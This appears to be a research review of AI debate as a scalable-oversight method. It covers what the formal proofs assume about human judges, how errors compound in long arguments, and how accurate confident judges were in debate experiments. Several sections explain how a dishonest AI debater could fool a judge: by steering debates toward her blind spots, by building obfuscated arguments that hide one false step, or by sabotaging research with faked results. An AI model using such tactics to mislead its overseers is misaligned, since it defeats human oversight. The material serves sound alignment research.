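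## What do the proofs about debate require of the human judge?

Most of the experiments described so far asked people how sure they were. The proofs about debate never ask the human judge this. She gives a verdict or answers yes or no, and wherever a protocol needs a probability, an AI system states it. Which psychological findings matter to a proof depends on which of these quantities it uses:

- stated confidence: the probability a person gives for her own answer
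- answer frequency: the share of answers to a question that are "yes", whether they come from many people or from one person asked repeatedly
- truth rate: the share of people's answers that are true

In the earlier potato example, people stated 95% confidence, 80% of the answers were "Ireland", and none of those answers were true. Calibration compares stated confidence with how often the answers are true, and most of the proofs use neither stated confidence nor calibration.

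### A judge who is always right

In 2018, Irving and colleagues modelled the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If someone gives her a solution to check, she can handle the larger class NP. By judging debates, she can handle PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will choose the correct answer if both debaters play perfectly.

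For example, no computer could count the primes with up to 100 digits by testing every number. But one debater can state how many primes there are in each half of the range, and the other can dispute the count for one half. They repeat this with the disputed half until, after about 330 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge decides whether it is prime.

The theorem assumes that the judge decides correctly. Suppose the debate is about how many primes are in a range, and she believes that 91 is prime. A dishonest debater can then win whether he states the counts or disputes them. If his opponent states the correct counts, he keeps disputing the half that contains 91 until only 91 is left. If he states the counts himself, he adds one to the total and claims 91 as the extra prime. The proof therefore requires the judge to be right on every question the debaters can reach. High average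 accuracy is not enough, because a dishonest debater can look for the questions she gets wrong.

### A judge whose answers vary

The 2018 theorem also allows the debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The honest debater must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check. In the simplest version, the human always gives the same answer to the same question. One AI system writes out the argument, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the human checks only that step. The number of answers needed from the human stays the same however long the argument is.

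People sometimes answer the same question differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model the judge as a random oracle, a black box that answers "yes" to each question with a fixed probability, independently each time. An argument becomes a procedure that puts many questions to the oracle and ends in "yes" or "no". Because the oracle's answers vary, so does the result. The correct answer is "yes" if the procedure ends in "yes" more than two-thirds of the time, and "no" if it does so less than one-third of the time.

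Tiny changes in the oracle's probabilities could add up over a long procedure, so the proof needs a limit on their effect. The limit takes the form of a Lipschitz condition. Suppose that a second judge says "yes" to each question nearly as often as the first, with a difference of at most δ. Then the chance that the whole procedure ends in "yes" must differ by less than K times δ. In symbols:

supₓ |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

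Here M is the procedure, O and O′ are the two judges, x is the question under debate, and z is a question for the judge. The number 1 stands for "yes", and "sup" means the largest difference over all questions.

If K is 1,000, an error of 0.0001 in the oracle's probabilities can change the probability of a "yes" result by up to 0.1, for example from 67% to 57%. An error of 0.0002 can lower it to 47%, so that "yes" is no longer the more likely result. K can be this large for a procedure that asks a thousand questions and ends in "yes" only if every answer is "yes". In general, K grows at most in proportion to the number of steps.

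In the protocol, the first system states at each step how likely a human is to answer "yes" to a question. The two systems then draw a random number together, which sets the answer for that step to "yes" with the stated probability. The second system can stop the debate at any step and object to the probability. Humans answer the question only after such an objection. They answer it many times, and the verifier compares the share of "yes" answers with the stated probability.

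One example in the paper is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first system leaves out a study and predicts a 3/4 probability that a human would see a clear flaw in it. If the second system objects, human raters look at the study. The first system wins if close to three-quarters of them see the flaw.

The number of human answers grows with K². With the constants in the published protocol, a K of 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, and the stated probability may be off by no more than 1 in 600. A K of 1,000 requires about 20 trillion answers, and the tolerance shrinks to 1 in 600,000. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the honest side wins 60% of the time, so reaching 99% would take a majority vote over about 130 debates. A computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, and a better analysis might reduce them.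 But growth with K² is hard to avoid, because measuring a frequency ten times as precisely takes a hundred times as many answers.

This theorem uses how often raters give each answer, so a rater who is barely persuaded that the study is flawed counts as much as one who is certain. Random errors don't matter as long as the AI system has predicted how often they occur. Whether the study is actually flawed doesn't affect who wins the dispute, so if 75% of raters wrongly see a flaw in sound research, a system that predicted 75% was right. The truth matters only for the assumption that the procedure, carried out with these human answers, usually reaches the right conclusion.

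Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible, and leave open whether debate can work when the oracle, which represents human judgment in their model, answers some questions incorrectly. They also say that the model may overstate the skill of AI systems, because it assumes that they can predict human answers very accurately.

### An AI system that states the probabilities

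In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, one system specialises in stating probabilities. The prover, Alice, breaks claims into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, says how likely they are to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
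3. Bob states probabilities for the answers to the subclaims. The protocol draws a set of answers at random from these probabilities and works out what they imply for the main claim. Alice gains on average if Bob's new probabilities contradict his old one in the direction she named.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
5. When they reach a leaf question, the human answers "yes" or "no", and the protocol compares her answer with Bob's last probability.

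The human never sees a request for a probability. If p is Bob's probability for the leaf claim, Alice's reward for the last step is

a(h − p)

where h is 1 if the human says "yes" and 0 if she says "no". Alice's choice a is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". If Bob says 99%, Alice says "too high" and the human says "no", Alice gains 0.99 points. If the human says "yes", Alice loses 0.01. Over many such questions she breaks even if the human says "no" once in a hundred times.

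The theorem treats the human's answer as fixed and correct. If the human's answers to a question vary, Alice's average reward is a(f − p), where f is the frequency of "yes". Bob can then protect himself only by stating f, so his training will push the probabilities he states towards f, even where f differs from the chance that the claim is true.

Letting Bob express uncertainty is meant to defeat obfuscated arguments, in which neither system can find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, he can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice cannot reliably find a subclaim where his probability is far off, so she gains little.

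Arguments that depend on very exact probabilities don't work under these rules, because Bob could lower many of the probabilities slightly and so defeat a correct conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, z′ a set of answers that may contain errors, and M the rule that turns answers into a conclusion. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero,

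P[z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ] ≤ ε for every subclaim i implies P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε

In words, if each answer has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. The value of ρ (rho) depends on how the subclaims support the conclusion:

| Support for the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|
| All 6 subclaims must be true | 6 |
| All 1,000 subclaims must be true | 1,000 |
| A majority of 99 studies, with 50 in favour | 50 |
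| A majority of many studies, with two-thirds in favour | 4 |

In the last row, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, a quarter of them would almost never be wrong at once. But the errors could coincide, with a 20% chance that a quarter of the studies are wrong together and an 80% chance that none are. The conclusion would then fail 20% of the time, four times as often as a single study. Stability has to hold in this worst case too, which is a sensible precaution with human judges, since the same cue can mislead them on many questions.

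The definition comes from a July 2026 version of the paper. The first preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem.

Under the corrected theorem, if Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she averages at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points by being honest, whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels in the argument. The theorem also shows that, whatever Alice does, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can hold her average to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, so she earns most by answering correctly.

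A second theorem gives tolerances for training when Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses the best reply. At equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly if two conditions hold. First, her ability to answer the subclaims and the stability of her arguments each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions. Second, training brings Alice and Bob each to within ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ points of their best payoffs.

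For Alice to be right 95% of the time, ε must be 1%. With a ρ of 4, the tolerance is then about 1 in 26,000 for three levels and about 1 in 420 million for ten. These extreme probabilities describe the AI systems and their training. The theorem does not include a tolerance for the human's errors, because it defines her answer to a leaf question as correct.

Bob can defeat an unstable argument from Alice even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safe, because the protocol then rejects a correct argument instead of accepting a false one. But requiring stability excludes most long chains of reasoning in which every step must hold. For mathematical subclaims, they suggest proofs that a computer can check, so that debate only has to cover the evidence that needs human judgment.

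### Catching a lie with yes-or-no answers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of stable arguments without an estimator. Alice answers yes or no to each subclaim. Bob calculates ρ for her argument and wins at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the leaf, Alice wins if the human agrees with her answer.

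If Alice says that two-thirds of the studies support a conclusion that is false, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the supposedly supporting studies. Bob picks one of those supporting studies at random, so he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie. Over d levels, his chance of reaching a false leaf claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average over many questions as in the result for prover-estimator debate. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does.

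When ρ is 4 and the debate has three levels, Bob catches a lie in at least 1 debate in 64. Repeating the debate 293 times gives him a 99% chance of catching it at least once. If every claim has 99 subclaims, checking all the leaves would take about 970,000 human answers.

The theorem assumes that the human makes no mistakes at the leaves. If she instead rejected 1% of true leaf claims at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the theorem's 293 debates 95% of the time, so a single defeat would not prove that she was lying. The designers would have to measure how often she loses, which would be 1% of debates if she is honest and at least 2.5% if she lies. A few thousand debates would be enough to tell these rates apart.

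With ten levels, the lie adds only about one defeat in a million debates. The designers would need on the order of 100 billion debates to detect this increase on top of a 1% error rate. They would need far fewer if the human wrongly rejected only about one true claim in a million. This calculation assumes her mistakes are random. If she always rejects the same true claim, a dishonest Bob can steer every debate towards it.

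Better rules cannot remove this limit unless they use some knowledge of how people judge. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ human answers to find the flaw in such an argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much supervision a debate needs by the smallest number of bits of it that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. When she inspects fewer parts of the debate, her decision depends more on getting each of them right.

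### Which psychological findings apply

| Protocol | What the human supplies | Who states probabilities | What the proof needs from her answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | a verdict | nobody | a truth rate of 100% |
| Doubly-efficient debate with a random oracle | many answers to one disputed question | the first AI system | a stable frequency of "yes" that the AI system can predict |
| Prover-estimator debate | yes or no to a leaf question | the estimator | a truth rate of 100% |
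| Li and colleagues' protocol | yes or no to a leaf question | nobody | a truth rate of 100% |

Nothing in the last column involves stated confidence. A judge who answers "yes" has the same effect on the debate whether she puts the odds at 2:1 or at a million to one. So the finding that people who say a million to one should say 9:1 is not in itself an objection to any of these proofs.

The same studies also measured truth rates, which do matter. Untrained people in the 1980 quiz were wrong on 15% of the answers they called certain. A debate judge also has to answer questions she is unsure about. But she can often look things up, such as the passport office's processing time in the holiday debate, so quiz results may underestimate her accuracy. Her accuracy on real leaf questions needs to be measured separately. Deceptive items are the most worrying part of the quiz evidence because a dishonest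 debater can predict the errors they cause.

Research on random slips and on wording is relevant to how often people will answer "yes" to a question. That frequency can be very unstable. The college graduates put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%, and later at 1 in 15 million. If asked whether the chance was below one in a thousand, most of them would probably have said "no" the first time and "yes" the second. An AI system can't predict the frequency of "yes" to such a question unless it knows exactly how people will see the question.

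The example also shows how the human judge can end up having to assess small probabilities again. If she must decide at a leaf question whether a step has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, she needs a sense of scale that people mostly lack, even though she only answers "yes" or "no". The judges in Barnes and Christiano's debates had this difficulty because the debaters disagreed about whether a step was nearly certain or merely very likely. A protocol that let the judge decline to answer when she was unsure would also reintroduce stated confidence.

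### The assumption of good human input

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. The developer would present a safety case, which sets out the claims that together show a system can be used safely for a given purpose, with evidence for each. In the paper's example, an AI agent does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. Training by debate is supposed to keep the agent's error rate too low for it to take all the harmful steps that sabotage would require.

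One of the proofs' main assumptions is good human input, which means that human answers reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions judges will face. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal but infeasible procedure in which the systems write out every possible argument and a judge assesses each one. A proof can show that debate gives nearly the same results as this procedure, but not that the results are true, which depends partly on the judges.

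For the safety case, the developer would need evidence that the human's systematic error stays within a limit when her answers are compared with reality. The developer would also need evidence of a limit on the systematic error of the AI model that stands in for her in most debates. The two errors can add up. If she is wrong about 1% of questions and the model disagrees with her about another 1%, the model may be wrong about 2%. The safety case therefore requires measuring how often her answers are true, which the theorems do not.

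Buhl and colleagues propose using trial debates on questions with known answers, in fields such as mathematics, as evidence. They concede that good results there may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check, and that people may have biases no one has noticed. They also say it is hard to know how low systematic error must be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and don't believe current techniques can support a strong version of it.

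They worry less about random errors, which they expect to average out during training. This is plausible if training only has to make honesty win more often than dishonesty, since an honest debater who loses 1% of debates by accident still does far better than a liar who loses 99%. It is less clear that random errors average out when a protocol depends on probabilities near one. A mistake about a true claim can only turn "yes" into "no", so no opposite mistake cancels it. If the judge makes this mistake 1% of the time, the frequency of "yes" will settle at 99% instead of 100%, however many answers the designers collect. Whether that matters depends on the argument's stability and depth.

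Perfect answers to leaf questions would not be sufficient either, because a dishonest system might use a term in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere. A judge who sees only one leaf cannot notice this, so she can be right about every leaf while the conclusion is false. In debates with cross-examination, the opponent can expose such contradictions by questioning separate copies of the system, but Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination.

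### Proofs that allow for mistakes

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) partly answers the question the 2023 paper left open, whether a proof can tolerate wrong answers from the human. It replaces the two debaters with a single AI system and considers computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers change. To reach a false result, the system must misreport more than that fraction of the answers, so a verifier can catch it with spot checks. If ε is 1%, for example, about 300 random checks would find a misreported answer 95% of the time. The paper's most efficient protocol for such computations needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε.

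A human who is wrong about fewer than 1% of the questions would do no harm in this example, whether her mistakes are random or systematic. But the condition excludes any argument that fails when a single step does. The condition is also closely related to stability, since Li and colleagues show that a computation that meets it has a ρ of at most about 1/ε. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. If three people are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong 0.7% of the time, but if the same cue misleads all three, the majority is no more reliable than one person.

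Most of the proofs also assume that the debaters already know how the judge will decide, but real systems have to learn this from her verdicts during training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who know only that the judge is one of a given set of possible judges and who never see the true answers. They construct problems in which the best learner makes at most m mistakes in total if every verdict is right, but some multiple of m × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. Wrong labels do much less harm in ordinary learning from labelled examples, where the number of mistakes grows only slightly faster than their number.

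Ignoring constant factors, if m is 10 and the judge is wrong in 1% of debates, the learner would give wrong answers about 10% of the time. Lechner and colleagues show that longer training may never bring this error rate down to 1%. They deliberately chose difficult problems, and nobody has yet measured how closely real debates resemble them.

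## What happens to a long argument when near-certain judgments fail?

If a judge is right about 99% of single steps and her errors are independent, she has an 82% chance of being right about all twenty steps of an argument. If she says 99% but is right about only 85% of them, as untrained people were in the 1980 quiz when they claimed certainty, that chance drops to 4%. Overconfidence of 14 points on each step therefore lowers the chance of getting all twenty right by 78 points. Judging a step is a different task from answering a quiz question, so the 4% is an illustration and not a forecast.

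### How errors accumulate

If an argument has n independent steps and each has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is

(1 − e)ⁿ ≈ exp(−ne)

The approximation is good when e is small. It depends only on ne, the expected number of errors, so making an argument ten times as long reduces its reliability as much as making every step ten times as likely to be wrong.

| Chance of error per step | All of 20 steps right | All of 1,000 steps right | Length at which an error becomes more likely than not |
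|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4% | practically never | 5 steps |
| 1% | 82% | 1 in 23,000 | 69 steps |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.998% | 99.9% | about 693,000 steps |

To be 95% sure that all twenty steps of an argument are correct, a person needs an error rate of about 1 in 390 per step. For a thousand steps, she needs a rate of about 1 in 19,500.

When the errors are not independent, the union bound still limits the damage. The chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the separate chances:

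P(at least one error) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

If each of twenty steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, adding those chances shows that the probability of at least one error is at most 20%. It is about 18% if the errors are independent. When each step has a 15% chance of being wrong, the sum is 300%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

The chance that a long argument is right depends heavily on how its errors are related. Suppose an argument has a hundred steps, each 99% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being right. If the errors all occur together, for instance because the judge is ill one day in a hundred and misreads everything that day, the chance rises to 99%. If every such argument contains exactly one wrong step, the whole argument is always wrong, even though each step is still 99% likely to be right.

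### When an opponent chooses the question

A debate seems to avoid this multiplication, because the judge answers only one leaf question. If a thousand-step argument contains a false step and the honest debater knows which one it is, the debater leads the judge to it, and she has to judge only that step correctly instead of all thousand.

The dishonest debater can lead her too. Suppose a correct argument has a thousand leaf claims, all of them true, and the judge would wrongly reject one true claim in a thousand, always the same ones. If somebody picked the leaf question at random, she would be wrong in 0.1% of debates. An opponent who knows her blind spots only needs one of them within reach. If they are scattered independently among N reachable questions, the chance that there is at least one is

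1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

For a thousand questions this is 63%. The judge still answers only one question per debate, but she is wrong on 63% of the questions she is actually asked, even though her average error is 0.1%. Reducing the 63% to 5% would require her blind spots to be as rare as 1 in 19,500, the same error rate that the thousand-step chain required.

There can be more reachable questions than leaf claims. Under the rules that Barnes and Christiano tested, debaters could also dispute whether a set of subclaims supports the answer. An argument that splits in two at every stage until it has a thousand leaves contains 999 such inferences. If the judge is as likely to misjudge each inference as each leaf claim, the chance that the argument contains a claim or inference she would misjudge rises from 63% to 86%.

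A debater defending a false answer has a similar advantage, because it can choose to build its argument on a false claim that seems obviously true to the judge. In the 1977 experiments, confident people were wrong about three times in four on deceptive items of this kind.

Random slips are less dangerous because debaters can't predict them and steer the debate towards them. If all the judge's errors were fresh slips at a rate of 0.1%, she would be wrong in 0.1% of debates whichever path the debaters took, although long or confusing wording might make slips more frequent. Because debaters can steer towards her other errors, testing a judge on randomly chosen leaf questions can make her look far more reliable than she will be in a debate. The test has to use questions that a debater selected to fool her.

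Changing who chooses the subclaims helps only partly. Barnes and Christiano considered letting both debaters propose the next subclaim and choosing between the proposals at random. Over ten rounds, a given debater would then have every proposal chosen in only 1 debate out of 1,024. But an honest debater who wants to show the judge a real flaw faces the same odds.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

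An honest debater can lead the judge to a flaw only if it knows where the flaw is. In experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano found that the dishonest side could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could identify the faulty step. They call this an obfuscated argument, and as far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they studied.

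Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A quick mathematical test shows that it is not prime. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into a thousand ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this from the test, but can't say which one without making progress on finding the factors, which is beyond any known method. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work in a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking its own proof.

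Formal logic provides a more general method. To support a false answer F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A" and "A implies F". An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can then split both claims in the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. Each claim is 99.9% likely to be true, but the answer they support is certainly false. Anyone who treated the claims as independent and multiplied their probabilities would give the answer a 37% chance.

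Debaters can express part of the dependence between claims. Barnes and Christiano have them state each probability on the assumption that the opponent's earlier claims are true. The honest debater can then describe the doubt correctly without locating the flaw, by saying that A is 50% likely and that "A implies F" has no chance of being true if A is true.

In a physics debate, the dishonest debater looks for subclaims that sound like what an honest debater would say. Each subclaim should probably be true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

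The judge now has to tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one that looks like it. One debater says that flaws are so rare that she should trust the argument, and the other says that there is probably a flaw somewhere. Every step she checks will be correct if the argument is honest, but almost every step will also be correct if it is obfuscated. She therefore has to distinguish a flaw rate of zero, or one in a million, from one in a thousand, and few people have an intuition for that difference.

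The judge could demand that the doubting debater point out the flaw, but this is fair only if that debater would be able to find it. Barnes and Christiano list reasons why an honest debater may fail to convince the judge that its opponent could find a flaw in its argument if there were one. The opponent may not be able to, or the honest debater may not know whether the opponent could. The honest debater may also know that the opponent could, but only from experience with many similar problems, which it cannot turn into an argument that a layperson can follow.

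Later researchers consider the problem serious but have not always encountered it. Buhl and colleagues consider obfuscated arguments the main reason why a debate could reach a different result from a full check of every step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, says such arguments reduce the honest opponent to random guessing. But *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports no significant trouble with obfuscation in debates where people wrote freely, quoted evidence and answered the judge's questions. Nobody in those debates had to split an argument into hundreds of steps, and the study leaves open whether harder questions would bring the problem back.

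### Searching for one flaw in a thousand steps

Suppose an argument has a thousand steps, one of them is wrong, and a judge checks steps at random. To have a 50% chance of finding the flaw, she needs 693 checks if steps can repeat, or 500 if they can't. For a 95% chance, she needs about 3,000 checks with repeats or 950 without.

These figures assume she makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that she always recognises the flaw but wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps. If she checks every step once, she will reject about ten sound steps along with the wrong one, so only one rejection in eleven is justified. A flawless argument of the same length would also produce about ten rejections, give or take three by chance, so she can learn almost nothing from the total about whether the argument is flawed. For nine in ten of her rejections to be justified, she could wrongly reject no more than one sound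 step in 9,000.

If the checker's mistakes are random slips, rechecking the eleven steps she rejected will correct most of them. On average, she will again reject the flawed step and only 0.1 sound steps. If she makes the same mistakes every time, she will reject all eleven again.

Choosing more cleverly which steps to check cannot greatly reduce the number of human answers needed either. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound for protocols that treat human judgment as a black box, and it applies even when an honest debater helps the judge choose what to check. For an argument that fails if any one of its thousand steps does, the debater and judge together need at least 900 human answers, or accurate predictions of such answers, to reach the right verdict 95% of the time.

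Barnes and Christiano point out that debate is hardly needed if that many checks are possible, because both sides could write out their arguments in full and let a model trained to imitate the human read every step. They originally hoped debate would let people trust arguments far too long for this. They now believe people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many flaws.

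### Doing without the location of the flaw

Prover-estimator debate responds directly to this problem by not requiring the estimator, Bob, to find the flaw. As in the earlier example, he can give each of ten subclaims a 10% chance of being the false one. If the prover, Alice, splits the chosen subclaim into ten and hides the flaw again, his doubt about each new claim is 1%, and after a third round it is 0.1%. Whichever claim she picks is probably true and his estimate for it is almost right, so obfuscation gains her almost nothing.

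Bob can use the same numbers against a correct argument. Suppose all thousand leaf claims are true and the answer depends on every one of them. Bob says the answer is false and gives each leaf claim a 0.1% chance of being false. He is completely wrong about the answer but only 0.1 percentage points off on each leaf, so Alice earns as little for telling the truth as she would for an obfuscated lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability, because without it their protocol rejects true arguments as well as false ones.

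A fallible judge makes matters worse for Alice. If she correctly says that Bob's 99.9% is too low, but the judge rejects 1% of true leaf claims, she loses 0.009 points on average. The theorem does not cover this case.

Barnes praised the technical work in the first version of the paper, but said it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In 2020 she had posed the problem as telling honest arguments of a certain kind from dishonest ones. A judge could always have protected herself by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but she would then have rejected the honest ones too. In Barnes's view, the new protocol does not solve the original examples. Her remaining hopes are that obfuscation turns out to be rare in practice, or that a future protocol can detect when the debaters have a quick way to see which branch contains the flaw.

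The two positions are compatible because they concern different failures. The theorem should reassure anyone who feared that a dishonest system would win by obfuscating, because it limits what such a system can gain from dishonesty even when the argument is unstable. It does not help someone who wants the answer to a question whose only known justification is a long and fragile argument, since the protocol will reject that argument even if it is correct. Barnes and Christiano think such questions are common. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in many answers without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

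Even where stability holds, Bob must learn to spread his doubt correctly, and the theorem does not show that ordinary training will teach him to. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models of one to eight billion parameters as prover and estimator on questions about long texts, with a stronger model as the judge. They rewarded the estimator directly for good calibration, but it did not improve steadily. In the published transcript, it gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had access to the text. An estimator facing an obfuscated argument would have to distinguish a 0.1% doubt from a 1% doubt. Guan and Hou did not test obfuscation, kept their debates shallow and used models far weaker than the leading ones. They do not think the result refutes the protocol.

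### Arguments that survive single errors

Some arguments have enough redundancy to withstand a few errors. Suppose a conclusion rests on a majority of 21 independent pieces of evidence, and the judge is right about each of them 85% of the time. If every piece really supports the conclusion, she will find a majority against it only about once in 14,000 cases. The same judge would get every step of a twenty-step chain right only 4% of the time.

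Redundancy also makes flaws easier to find. If a thousand-step argument fails only when at least a hundred steps are wrong, seven random checks of a failed argument have a better than even chance of finding a wrong step, and 29 have a 95% chance. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps can still tell the difference, because she will reject about 11% of the steps she checks in a failed argument and only 1% in a flawless one.

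Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how a software developer can supply this kind of evidence. A reviewer reading a large change to a program often cannot find the bugs, but can guess where they are likely to be and ask for tests there. No single test has to be conclusive, because if a serious bug would make each of ten tests fail half the time, independently, the chance of all ten passing despite the bug would be only 1 in 1,024.

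All of these examples depend on the errors being independent. Ten tests written by someone who misunderstood what the program should do may all pass while the program does the wrong thing. If one misleading cue determines the judge's answer on all 21 pieces of evidence, she is wrong about the conclusion 15% of the time rather than once in 14,000. Stability allows for errors that occur together, but it guarantees little unless each error is rare. In the earlier example of a two-thirds majority of studies, a 15% chance of error per study guarantees only that the conclusion is wrong at most 60% of the time.

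Chen and colleagues argue that a result which changes when a few human answers change is not very meaningful, since people make mistakes. That is a good reason to distrust a fragile argument built on matters of opinion, but it applies less well to a mathematical proof or a safety analysis in which every part must work, because such an argument can be fragile and still be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it an open problem to determine when stable arguments exist, especially in messy real debates.

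## How accurate have confident human judges been in debate experiments?

Since 2023, several teams have had people judge whole debates on questions with known answers and state how sure they were of each verdict. In one of these experiments, 12% of the verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were wrong. The judges' error rates given earlier in this report come from quizzes or invented examples, not from debate experiments.

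### Stories the judge could not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports 154 debates among 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. Each debate concerned a question about a science-fiction story, with one right and one wrong answer. The researchers picked questions that most readers had got wrong after 45 seconds with the text, but that everyone had got right with unlimited time. Two debaters who had read the story each defended a different answer. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

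Most judges began with probabilities close to 50%, and they chose the right answer 84% of the time. For comparison, the researchers also ran 96 sessions of consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who defends the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 74% of these sessions. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates.

Judges of human debates were only slightly more accurate when they were highly confident. When they finished at 95% confidence or more, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for all verdicts. Odds of about 7:1 would have matched their accuracy at that confidence level. Players of the 1977 betting game were wrong just as often on answers to which they had given odds of at least 50:1.

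The paper does not give the number of verdicts behind the 88%. If all 154 had been in this group, the true error rate could plausibly lie between 8% and 18%. With 50 verdicts, the range would be about 6% to 24%. Either number of verdicts is far too small to test claims of 99% or 99.9%. The published calibration curve is less specific, since its top group covers 90% to 100% and includes probabilities judges stated before the end of the debate. It shows overconfidence in that range for both debate and consultancy, with human and AI experts alike. Below 90%, judges of human debates were underconfident.

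Some of the errors may be in the answer key. Debaters rated the official answers afterwards and considered about 3% of them wrong and another 10% completely ambiguous. The researchers therefore estimate that even an ideal judge would agree with the key only about 92.5% of the time, or somewhat more if she could guess which answer the question's author had in mind. An error rate of 1% would be hard to demonstrate with such a key.

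The researchers also looked for the causes of each mistaken verdict, and often found more than one. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater had left out important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument. In a third of them, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing her mind, so nobody could answer the argument that had convinced her.

The two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them. That record is compatible with a true error rate of up to 8%, and choosing the best judges after seeing the results makes them look more accurate than they are.

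In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used the same collection of questions but with language models as debaters. They trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. With the most persuasive debaters, these judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% in consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

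Khan and colleagues also found that judges were better calibrated after debate than after consultancy. Verdicts at or above any given confidence level were more accurate after debate. These comparisons do not show how often judges who are 99% sure are wrong.

### Claims on which judges already had an opinion

To study judges with strong views on the subject being debated, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose COVID-19 for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Their 51 American judges included people with mainstream views on the pandemic and people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. They judged 448 debates between two copies of the language model GPT-4o on questions such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

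Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy lowered it from 61% to 60%. But of the judges who began with at least 70% confidence in the wrong answer, only a third switched to the right one after the debate, and 13% of those who began equally confident in the right answer switched to the wrong one.

Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, most of all when their confidence was above 80%. Rahman and colleagues plot this as a curve but give no error rate for verdicts given with 95% confidence or more.

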